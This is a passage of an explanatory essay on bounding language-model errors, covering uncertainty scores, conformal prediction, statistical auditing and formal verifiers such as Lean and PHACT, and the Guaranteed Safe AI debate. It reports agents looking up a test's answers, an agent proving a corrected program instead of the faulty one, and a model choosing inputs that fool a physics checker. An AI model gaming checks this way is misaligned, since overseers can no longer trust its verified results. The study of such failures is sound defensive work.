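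Experts can also be wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each problem to two experts where they could, and a third settled any disagreement. Comparing a model with the final grade assumes that grade is correct, so a model can at best match it. For a firm choosing between a model and an accountant, a fairer test would also count how often one expert working alone accepts a proof that the others reject.

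### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics is an unusually good subject for training a checker, because reference answers are easy to get and experts can usually agree on whether a proof works. Software has a similar advantage. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post points out that someone who claims to have found a security hole in a program can demonstrate it by breaking in. But another notes that this shows only that a particular fault is real, and a program that has survived every attack so far may still have a hole.

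In open-ended work, the correct verdict may be a matter of opinion. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports on nine AI systems that reviewed real papers in machine learning and astrophysics. A panel examined the faults the systems reported in clean copies of the papers. In the machine-learning papers, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the reported faults clearly false for six systems, and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. In the astrophysics papers, the share judged clearly false was below 9% for every system except two open models.

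These are false-alarm rates. They don't measure false acceptance, since a reviewer can report only real faults and still miss most of them. The averages also combine types of comment with very different rejection rates. The panel rejected 30% of the frontier systems' mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers and 67% of those to the machine-learning papers, but only 3% of their general comments. General comments may be more accurate, or vague criticism may be harder to prove false.

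A tax firm could copy much of DeepSeek's method. Accountants could score a sample of returns and the model's reports on them, and the firm could train a checker and a meta-verifier on those scores. Many tax faults, such as a receipt from the wrong year, are easy to confirm once someone points them out, so the automatic labelling could work too. The labels would cost more than reference answers in mathematics, and some would become wrong whenever the law changed. For a question such as whether a client's new business will survive, the firm would have to wait years for a label. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that some kinds of AI safety research are much easier to evaluate than others.

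A tax return also differs from a proof in that it can omit information needed to check it. A complete proof contains everything a competent reader needs to judge it, so a better reader makes fewer mistakes. But if a client doesn't mention income from a second business, every line of the return can be consistent and every receipt genuine. More training in reading returns would not reveal the omission. The checker would need the client's bank records, or someone would have to ask the client.

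## Whether statistics alone can bound the errors

A trained checker's verdicts come with no bound on how often they are wrong. Statistical methods can supply one without a model of tax law or an explanation of how the network works. They need examples with known answers, and many also use an uncertainty score, which should be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Four kinds of uncertainty score

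The score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A low product can indicate uncertainty about the fact, but the product also falls as the answer gets longer.

Another kind of score measures agreement between samples. The program samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. One such score, semantic entropy, is in its simplest form −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Five answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of three against two gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. The consistency check that Kalai and co-authors ran was a version of this with two samples.

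The network's internal states are a third source. A program can read the activity of the network's components, as Nguyen and co-authors' program did, or measure how far that activity is from its usual pattern. Both methods require access to the network itself, which companies that sell the use of a model usually withhold.

The last kind is self-report, in which the user asks the model how confident it is, or shows it its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the prompt.

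### How well the scores find errors

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of these scores on four tasks with three models. Its main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

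They then ranked the scores on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of score pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13. A tau of 0.1 means that two rankings put a pair of scores in the same order 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings were more consistent when the task stayed the same and the model changed.

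| Task | What counted as a failure | Agreement between models (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from a supplied document | Any statement that the document contradicts or does not support | 0.34 |
| Short factual questions | A wrong answer | 0.66 |
| Long factual answers | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 0.71 |
| Questions about things that do not exist | Answering as though they did | 0.30 |

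The scores that performed best overall combined token probabilities with a comparison of meanings. Scores that measured how unusual the activity was inside the network did badly, and two of them were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucination may not look unusual inside the network, because the model produces it the same way as its other answers.

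In one case, where Llama-2-13B wrote from a supplied document, none of the 46 uncertainty scores did as well as counting tokens. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.75, and the best score had 0.69. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and the share with at least one unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of the answers to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, counting tokens was barely better than guessing, so it would hardly help a firm that wanted only two-page summaries.

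The study supports the forum essay's doubts about uncertainty scores, but only for the models it tested, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because people had already labelled the hallucinations in the models' answers to the document task. All were released in 2023 and are small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about the systems of 2026.

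### Tests on newer models

Wang and Zhang compared 24 scoring methods that need only a model's text, using four sets of questions and four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best in every test, but comparing several candidate answers and combining different signals both generally worked well. So even with newer models, a score still needs to be tested on the task where it will be used.

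Some scores may improve as models do. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that accept images as well as text. On multiple-choice science questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.89 with Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. However, methods of this kind gave real gains only with the strongest models. A method that relied on the model to indicate when it should abstain reached an AUROC of 0.63.

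Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of self-report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, then compared the remaining probabilities with the results.

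| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share the model settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 conjectures, but it settled nine. Its AUROC was still 0.714, because it usually gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle. This evidence is thin, since five of the nine successes came from two lines of argument. The model was also predicting its success before it started work, which is a different task from checking a finished answer.

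Overconfidence like this is easier to repair than a poor ranking. A program can keep a record of past results and replace each stated confidence with the success rate that usually follows it. But if a model gives every answer the same confidence, this correction can't separate the good answers from the bad. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a model can be calibrated by reporting the overall rate every time. If 80% of the tax firm's returns are right, a model that assigns each one 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5.

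### A guarantee from 99 examples

Conformal prediction turns any uncertainty score, good or bad, into a guarantee. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the method limits how often the right answer is missing from the set. Suppose the tax firm uses a model to sort expenses into categories and wants the set to contain the right category at least 90% of the time:

1. An accountant finds the right category for 99 expenses that played no part in training the model.
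2. For each expense, a program takes the probability that the model gave to the right category and subtracts it from 1. A high score means the model found the right category unlikely.
3. The program sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new expense, the program keeps every category with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives travel 0.60, meals 0.25, equipment 0.10 and other costs 0.05, the set is "travel or meals".

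The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every order of the 99 old expenses and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The new expense's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right category.

With *n* examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method needs at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. The proof does not involve hypotheses, beliefs or the model's internals. The method works even for a model with no information about expenses, though the sets would then have to include almost every category.

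A weak uncertainty score therefore makes conformal prediction's sets larger, but the promised coverage still holds. The findings of Agnimo and colleagues count only against the usefulness of those sets.

### What an average can hide

The 90% is an average over all questions. Suppose nine tenths of the expenses are domestic and one tenth are foreign. If the sets contain the right category for every domestic expense and for no foreign one, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. The guarantee holds exactly, even though a client whose expenses are all foreign would never get a set containing the right category.

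The firm can set a separate threshold for foreign expenses if it has enough labelled examples of them. But it has to think of separating them first, and the next weak spot may be a category nobody has thought of, such as expenses with handwritten receipts.

The error rate can also be higher than average among the answers a firm most wants to use. Suppose half of the sets contain a single category and the other half contain all of them. The full sets are never wrong, so all the errors are in the single-category sets. If overall coverage is 90%, then 20% of the single-category sets are wrong. A firm that recorded single-category answers automatically and sent the rest to an accountant would have twice the error rate it expected in its automatic records.

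The guarantee also averages over possible samples of labelled examples, but a firm usually draws only one. With 99 examples, the true coverage for a particular sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 1,000 examples by about one.

### Removing claims until the rest are safe

A chatbot writes text rather than choosing from a short list of categories. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by deleting claims. Their program splits an answer from GPT-4 into separate claims and asks the model for five more answers to the same question. A claim that appears in most of those answers gets a high confidence score. The program then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest.

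To choose the threshold, the researchers labelled the claims in 50 answers for each of three sets of questions. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim was supported. They then picked a threshold high enough for the required share of answers, as the tax firm did with its 99 expenses. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so some threshold always works.

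For short biographies, the share of answers without any unsupported claim rose from 30% to 80%, and the program kept about half of the claims. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, it deleted his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper work and his books. For factual questions from Google users, the program deleted fewer claims, about a quarter, and the share of fully supported answers rose by about 15 points.

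This is a guarantee for open-ended text, and it required very little labelling. But it is less useful when a model is often wrong, since a fifth of the biographies could still contain a falsehood after losing half their content. Better models and better scores should improve this result. Neither would help if an answer left out something important, because the method only deletes claims.

### When the questions or the settings change

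Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the labelled ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured the effect with 16 older open models and multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They set the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several fell short of it on more than half.

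Their remedy gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. A program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimates how much more common such questions are in the new subject. The weighting raised coverage most where the ordinary method had failed worst. It also made the sets somewhat larger, and it needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers.

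The theorem behind this remedy guarantees 90% minus a quantity that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects. Nobody can calculate that quantity without the right answers for the new subject, and a firm that had those answers could use them to set a new threshold instead.

Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the quantization, which is the numerical precision of the model's stored parameters. Companies often change such settings to save memory or time. At the lowest temperature in the study, across eight small models on a hard multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used to set the threshold. When they did not match, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low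 as 50.8%. Failures were concentrated at low temperatures, and in other cases the same kind of mismatch did little harm or even raised coverage.

For the firm's expense, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. Travel rises from 0.60 to 0.83, and meals fall from 0.25 to 0.14. Meals are now below the cut-off of 0.15, so the set shrinks to "travel", although the model and the expense have not changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that a firm can protect itself by finding a threshold for every setting it might use and applying the most cautious one. The problem comes from how people use the method, and ordinary engineering discipline can fix it.

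Hostile or misleading content is harder to manage. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added plausible false claims to a model's answers after choosing the threshold. As the share of these claims rose, the share of fully correct answers fell sharply, to below the target. The scores could not reliably separate the added claims from true ones.

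### What a run of passes proves

The simplest guarantee comes from testing a system and counting its failures. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. So if a system passes all 3,000, testers can state with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way.

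| Independent tests, all passed | Limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in 3,000 raises it from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Like conformal prediction, the calculation assumes nothing about how the system works, but it does depend on how people run the tests:

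- The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 returns came from 30 preparers who each got everything right or everything wrong, the limit would be about 9.5%.
- Someone has to recognise the failures. If the accountant misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
- The firm has to count every attempt. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If developers try 20 such versions, each on fresh tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

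A system can also pass a test by finding the answers. Dai and colleagues built a test from simulated cases, such as companies that might default on their debts, and hid some of the facts that decided each outcome, so even an ideal reader would sometimes be wrong. AI agents that could reach the test's answers looked them up and scored 100%. When the researchers compared the same predictions with the true probabilities, they were less accurate than the ideal reader's.

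The limit applies only to returns drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the system always fails on one kind of return, which makes up one in a million. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, and the limit of 0.1% will still be true. But a fraudster who discovers the fault can send only that kind of return, and the system will fail on all of them.

Smaller changes in the mix of returns raise the limit less. If no kind of return becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can be at most ten times the old limit, which is 1%. A firm might reasonably assume this about next month's ordinary clients, but it cannot assume it about a kind of return that did not exist during testing, because that kind's frequency in the tests was zero, and ten times zero is still zero.

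### How far this answers the charge

The forum essay's author doubts that strong assurances are possible for a system not designed for formal verification. For a large volume of similar work, the firm can answer that doubt without predicting the future. It can let the model prepare 10,000 returns, hold them back, and have an accountant rework 300 chosen at random. If she finds no mistakes, the 1% limit applies to that batch.

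This holds even if the tax law has just changed or fraudsters supplied half of the documents, because the randomness comes from her choice of returns. It does require that the fraudsters cannot tell which returns she will pick and that she can recognise a faulty one. The firm then draws a new sample for the next batch. Most businesses would find this guarantee useful, and it requires reworking 3% of the returns but no formal decision framework.

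Statistical auditing does not help with decisions that cannot wait for an audit. A chatbot answers immediately, and an agent that deletes files or sends payments may do damage before anyone draws a sample. Auditing also doesn't help much when one failure would be a disaster. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million tests with known answers, and for many tasks people could not produce that many answers.

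The essay's objection is justified in those cases, but the missing framework does not cause the difficulty. The coin learner followed Bayes' rule exactly and still became almost certain of something false. To bound the errors on inputs nobody has sampled, a developer needs either a justified assumption about what those inputs can be or a proof that applies to all of them.

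## Whether an outside formal checker solves the problem or moves it

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, and its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A developer can therefore let a language model propose answers and have a separate program accept or reject them. The strictest such program is a proof checker like Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. When it rejects a proof, it reports what went wrong and the model tries again. However many times the model fails, a false statement is accepted only if the checker or its rules are faulty. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to follow the proof it receives and can reject any program that comes without one.

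### The case for provable software

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, argues that professional programming needs this design because small error rates compound in a large program, as they do in a long task. If each of 5,000 parts has a 99.9% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the whole program has less than a 1% chance of being correct. He also considers hallucination "essential, not accidental" to current AI, which computes the most likely answer rather than the right one.

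Meyer's remedy starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy. In programming, this is often a contract. Its precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition describes what must be true of the output. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the contract on every allowed input. Meyer would let models draft both the program and the contract, with a verifier checking at each step that they agree. He concedes that writing formal requirements is as hard as programming, and that people almost never get both right the first time. He also accepts that casual software, such as a demonstration for investors, doesn't need this level of correctness.

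In a rebuttal, Sepulveda-Jimenez endorses the combination of AI and proof but rejects three of Meyer's premises:

- **Independent errors.** If errors have shared causes, a program is entirely right more often than Meyer's formula predicts. In the extreme case, one rare misunderstanding causes every error, and all 5,000 parts are right together 99.9% of the time. But shared causes do harm when one part has to catch another's mistakes, as they did when the tax firm's three checkers voted.
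- **Software either works or is useless.** Business software can be valuable if it fails rarely on the inputs it actually receives.
- **Hallucination is essential to current AI.** If a system releases only what a verifier accepts, its hallucination rate is zero relative to the verifier's logic.

The last point is true by construction, so its value depends on what the verifier has to prove. The remaining problem, which Sepulveda-Jimenez himself identifies, is that if related models write both the specification and the program, they may make the same mistake in both.

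### How a specification fails

Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A verifier would correctly certify the program, although it is useless.

The table shows the effect of repairing the specification when the input is 3, 1, 3.

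| Specification | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is also in the input that every number in the output appears, and the reverse | 1, 3 |
| The output is in ascending order and contains each number as often as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

The second version requires the same numbers but not the same number of copies of each, so a program can still drop one of the 3s. Only the last version forces the program to sort the list.

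The same fault can occur in real software. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from problems that users reported in Python projects. In one task, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the edges of the box that should contain it. A specification requiring only that every point lie inside the box would allow a box a thousand times too large, so the one in *SWE-PROOF* also requires each side of the box to touch a point.

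Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved, according to the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|
| The report of the problem | 85.0% |
| The report and the location of the fault | 88.2% |
| The report and a verifier, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
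| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A verifier gave the agent almost no benefit when the agent had to write its own specification. The proofs were not the obstacle, since the success rate fell by at most 1.6 points when Ma and colleagues also required the agent to prove its program against that specification and submit a patch that matched the proven program. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications the agent wrote passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of what the program had to do. An agent can then prove that its program meets every stated requirement even if the program fails an unstated one.

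The gain from a correct specification shows its value, but not how to get one for a new problem. The model that wrote the correct specifications could see the human solution and the hidden tests, which a programmer fixing a new fault doesn't have.

### Proofs about the wrong program

A verifier works on code in its own language, so a firm's program, which may be in Python, has to be translated, and the proof covers the translation rather than the original. Ma and colleagues say they rely on evidence rather than proof for three things: that the specification expresses what people wanted, that the assumptions about existing code are true, and that the verified program behaves like the Python code. To check the third for their reference programs, they ran a Python version of each one and the repaired project code on at least 100,000 generated inputs and looked for differences. They acknowledge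 that their central claim, that a verified program solves the task, "is not a proof".

Translation can defeat verification completely if the same agent controls the translation and the proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and then return the average. A faulty version adds 1 to the total only once, so for the list 0, 0 it returns 1/2 instead of 1. If an agent corrects that mistake while translating, it can write a valid proof about the corrected program rather than the faulty one in use.

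Lahiri tested several methods on 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones. An agent with a verifier and no further restrictions "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones, so its proofs separated the two groups no better than chance. A language model that judged the programs without proofs was right 72% of the time.

His own method divides the work into stages. The agent translates without seeing the goal, and safeguards stop it from changing the translation while it searches for a proof. To call a program faulty, it must prove that the program fails on a particular input, because failure to find a proof may mean only that the search was poor. The method gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of its verdicts were right. His figures imply that it approved about five of the 103 faulty programs. Most of its wrong verdicts came from mistaken preconditions,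 meaning the agent had misunderstood which inputs the program was supposed to handle.

A formal model can also misrepresent the world around the software. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited his own restaurant's payment software, which has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. A program called a model checker explored every state that a simplified model of the system could reach. The audit, which also used other tests, found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. Dubray patched the software, and the model checker then found a fault in the patch, which he also fixed.

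A single request to the payment company's test server showed that its replies had a different form from the one the software expected, so an entire recovery procedure could never run. The audit could not have found this error because it relied on an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's server, and the emulator was built on the same misreading as the software. This is one case, and the developer was examining his own system with help from the same family of AI models that wrote it. But it shows why a model of the world used in a proof still needs ordinary tests.

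### A checker that the model can deceive

A checker can apply the right rules to the wrong question. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) demonstrates this with PHACT, a system in which a language model proposes a physical design and an ordinary program tests it against known equations. The program returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

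One request is to confirm that two orbiting objects with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns have a chirp mass of 50 suns. Physicists calculate chirp mass from the two masses, and here it is 28.1 suns, so the system should refuse. But if the model can choose which masses the checker uses, it can submit two masses of about 57.4 suns each, which do have a chirp mass of 50. The checker then certifies a correct calculation for the wrong pair of objects. The model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials on requests of this kind.

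Vyas and Stoev prevent this by having the checker read the fixed masses from the request and calculate the chirp mass itself. The model can choose only the parts of a design that the request leaves open. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 impossible requests from five fields, including electronics and drug formulation.

| Set-up | False approvals out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Model alone, forbidden to decline | 7 |
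| Model alone, allowed to answer "impossible" | 2 |
| Model with a checker that accepts the model's figures | 2 |
| Model with a checker that takes fixed figures from the request | 0 |

Vyas and Stoev call the model's fault structural because, they argue, it cannot decline. Their own results count against this. Giving the model permission to decline removed five of the seven false approvals, but the model then also refused four requests that it could have met. The badly designed checker did no better on the impossible requests than permission alone.

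The well-designed checker gave no false certificates in 80 trials, including trials with a second model and with a fault that Vyas and Stoev deliberately put into the program. The design matters more than the number of trials, because it gives the model no way to alter the fixed figures. The checker also made the system more useful, raising the number of valid designs on 50 feasible requests from 26 to 44.

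This guarantee applies only when the system answers "certified". The system answers "impossible" after several different attempts fail for the same reason. Those failures don't prove that a request is impossible, and the system gave this answer for one request that could be met. A certificate also shows only that a design satisfies the program's equations. A drug mixture that satisfies them may still separate in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out.

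The language model is hardly necessary when the equations have a direct solution. Vyas and Stoev tried seven electronic filter problems and seven chirp-mass problems, and a simple program without a language model solved all of them. In these cases, the model is useful for interpreting requests written in ordinary language.

### Whether the loop reaches an answer

A checker that never approves anything is safe but useless, so it matters how often the model eventually succeeds. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a four-stage process in which the model writes a program, gets it to compile, finds facts that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats, and completes the proof. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, independently of earlier attempts, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average. The whole process therefore averages 4/δ attempts,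 or 8 if δ is 0.5 and 40 if δ is 0.1. As long as δ is above zero, the process eventually reaches "verified" with probability 1.

All 90,000 trials succeeded, but they were simulations based on the same assumptions as the theorem, so they don't show that real models behave this way. A real model may repeat the same mistake at every attempt. Meyer describes a "hallucination loop", in which a programmer follows a plausible but wrong suggestion and keeps asking the model to improve it. In PHACT, the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached no verdict on any of the 25 impossible requests. If the specification is wrong, the theorem shows only that the loop will eventually verify a program against that specification.

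### Tests and answer keys

Most outside checks are less strict than a proof. A program runs a set of tests or compares an answer with a stored one, and the result can be no better than the tests or the stored answer. The tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct patches and accept some incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the tests for 425 of the 500 tasks. Ma and colleagues had a language model write new tests to look for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the human solution. It found such inputs for 134 of the patches, nearly a third. Some of these patches may be acceptable, because a user's report can allow more than one behaviour, but the original tests let many doubtful patches through.

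OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark: tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests. Mathematics benchmarks that rely on stored answers have similar faults. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, released an update to its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

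A formal proof can be checked without a stored answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs. Lean can check whether those proofs are valid, but not whether the formal theorem means the same as the manuscript's claim. A mathematician still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which is usually much less work than following the proof. Someone also has to make sure the proof doesn't use "sorry", a placeholder that lets a writer skip a step. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, people or models have to read the arguments, and OpenAI says these results could contain errors.

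### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same idea to AI systems that act in the world. Their design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

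For example, a tax firm might let an agent pay its clients' tax bills. The specification could be that no client's account ever falls below $500. The world model would describe how payments change a balance, including delays and bank charges. The agent could make a payment only after the verifier had proved that it would not take the account below $500.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, objects to the larger ambitions of this approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to analyse usefully. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that such analysis is unlikely to be practical for transformers, but replies in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the design doesn't depend on it. In the design,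 a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world checks a proof about each proposed action rather than about the model.

Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection is to the world model. Once a developer has proved that a system is safe according to a world model, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. In his words, "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers studied the threats directly. His example is a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety. He took this to mean a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which would need far more biology than anyone knows.

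Omohundro replies that they intended something simpler, in which a board of biologists would approve a list of safe sequences and the gatekeeper would prevent the machine from making anything else. This is much easier to prove, and it would be useful because no AI system could obtain an exception by persuasion. But the reply also illustrates the objection, since the board now has to judge which sequences are safe, and no proof covers its mistakes. People can at least examine one list carefully in advance instead of judging every request as it arrives.

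Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives a more general answer in the same essay. A world model can leave out details and still support a guarantee, as long as everything in it is true. Suppose the only fact in the model is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the specification requires less than 60, the system is provably safe, even though nobody knows the exact temperature. If the specification requires less than 40, the proof fails, even if the real temperature is 20. Computer scientists call such a cautious model a sound overapproximation.

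It is hard to make the model both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is hopeless for the systems people worry about most, and another commenter asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. The facts needed to model a bank balance are few and clear, but nobody has equations that cover every way a person could react to a chatbot that might manipulate them.

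Another critic uses spaceflight to show how much a proof can leave out. Engineers formally verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, which ruled out certain design errors but didn't guarantee a safe landing. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. The critic adds that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system answering is the one described in the proof.

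This critic also says that advocates expect failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe considers that unfair, because the safety specification can include an acceptable probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but a developer still has to justify the probabilities in the world model, probably with the kind of data the accountant collects. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs, so that it can switch to a safe backup if observations contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says that monitoring would be pointless if the developers had a guarantee. His criticism applies to a guarantee about the world, but if the guarantee depends on assumptions, people have good reason to monitor them.

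By early 2025 the programme had produced few practical results. Hatfield-Dodds called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender agreed that no compelling demonstration existed, but pointed out that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research agency, was among those funding projects to test it. Ammann notes that passenger aviation and railways already use formal methods in related ways. The later experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Lahiri show progress with software, but neither deals with a world model of anything outside a computer.

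### Which view the results support

Neither Lean nor PHACT's checker, which only evaluates equations, has probabilities for hypotheses, a rule for updating them or a table of losses. Yet both can prevent certain language model errors with complete reliability. Like the accountant's sample, they provide a guarantee without a formal decision framework in the model. This is strong evidence against the missing-framework view's explanation of unreliable verification.

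The results do less to challenge the forum essay's doubt about strong assurances for systems not designed for formal verification, because the assurances here cover only the outputs that pass the checker. The language model is as fallible as before, and the results are not evidence of how it would behave without the checker.

These results support the engineering view most, because the definition of an engineering problem used here counts system design as a remedy. They support it only for tasks where someone can write the specification. Meyer's comparison of prompts with requirements suggests why this limit is hard to remove. A person who asks for software in ordinary language often hasn't decided exactly what it should do, and a proof checker can't make that decision.

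For a tax return, a program can prove that every rate matches the published table, and it can apply many of the rules once someone has translated them correctly. But whether a dinner was a business expense depends on what happened there, so the checker would have to return "unknown". The firm then has to decide whether to pay the accountant $100 to find out. That decision depends on probabilities and costs, so the firm can make it using Bayes' rule but not Lean. A formal decision framework is therefore still useful outside the language model.
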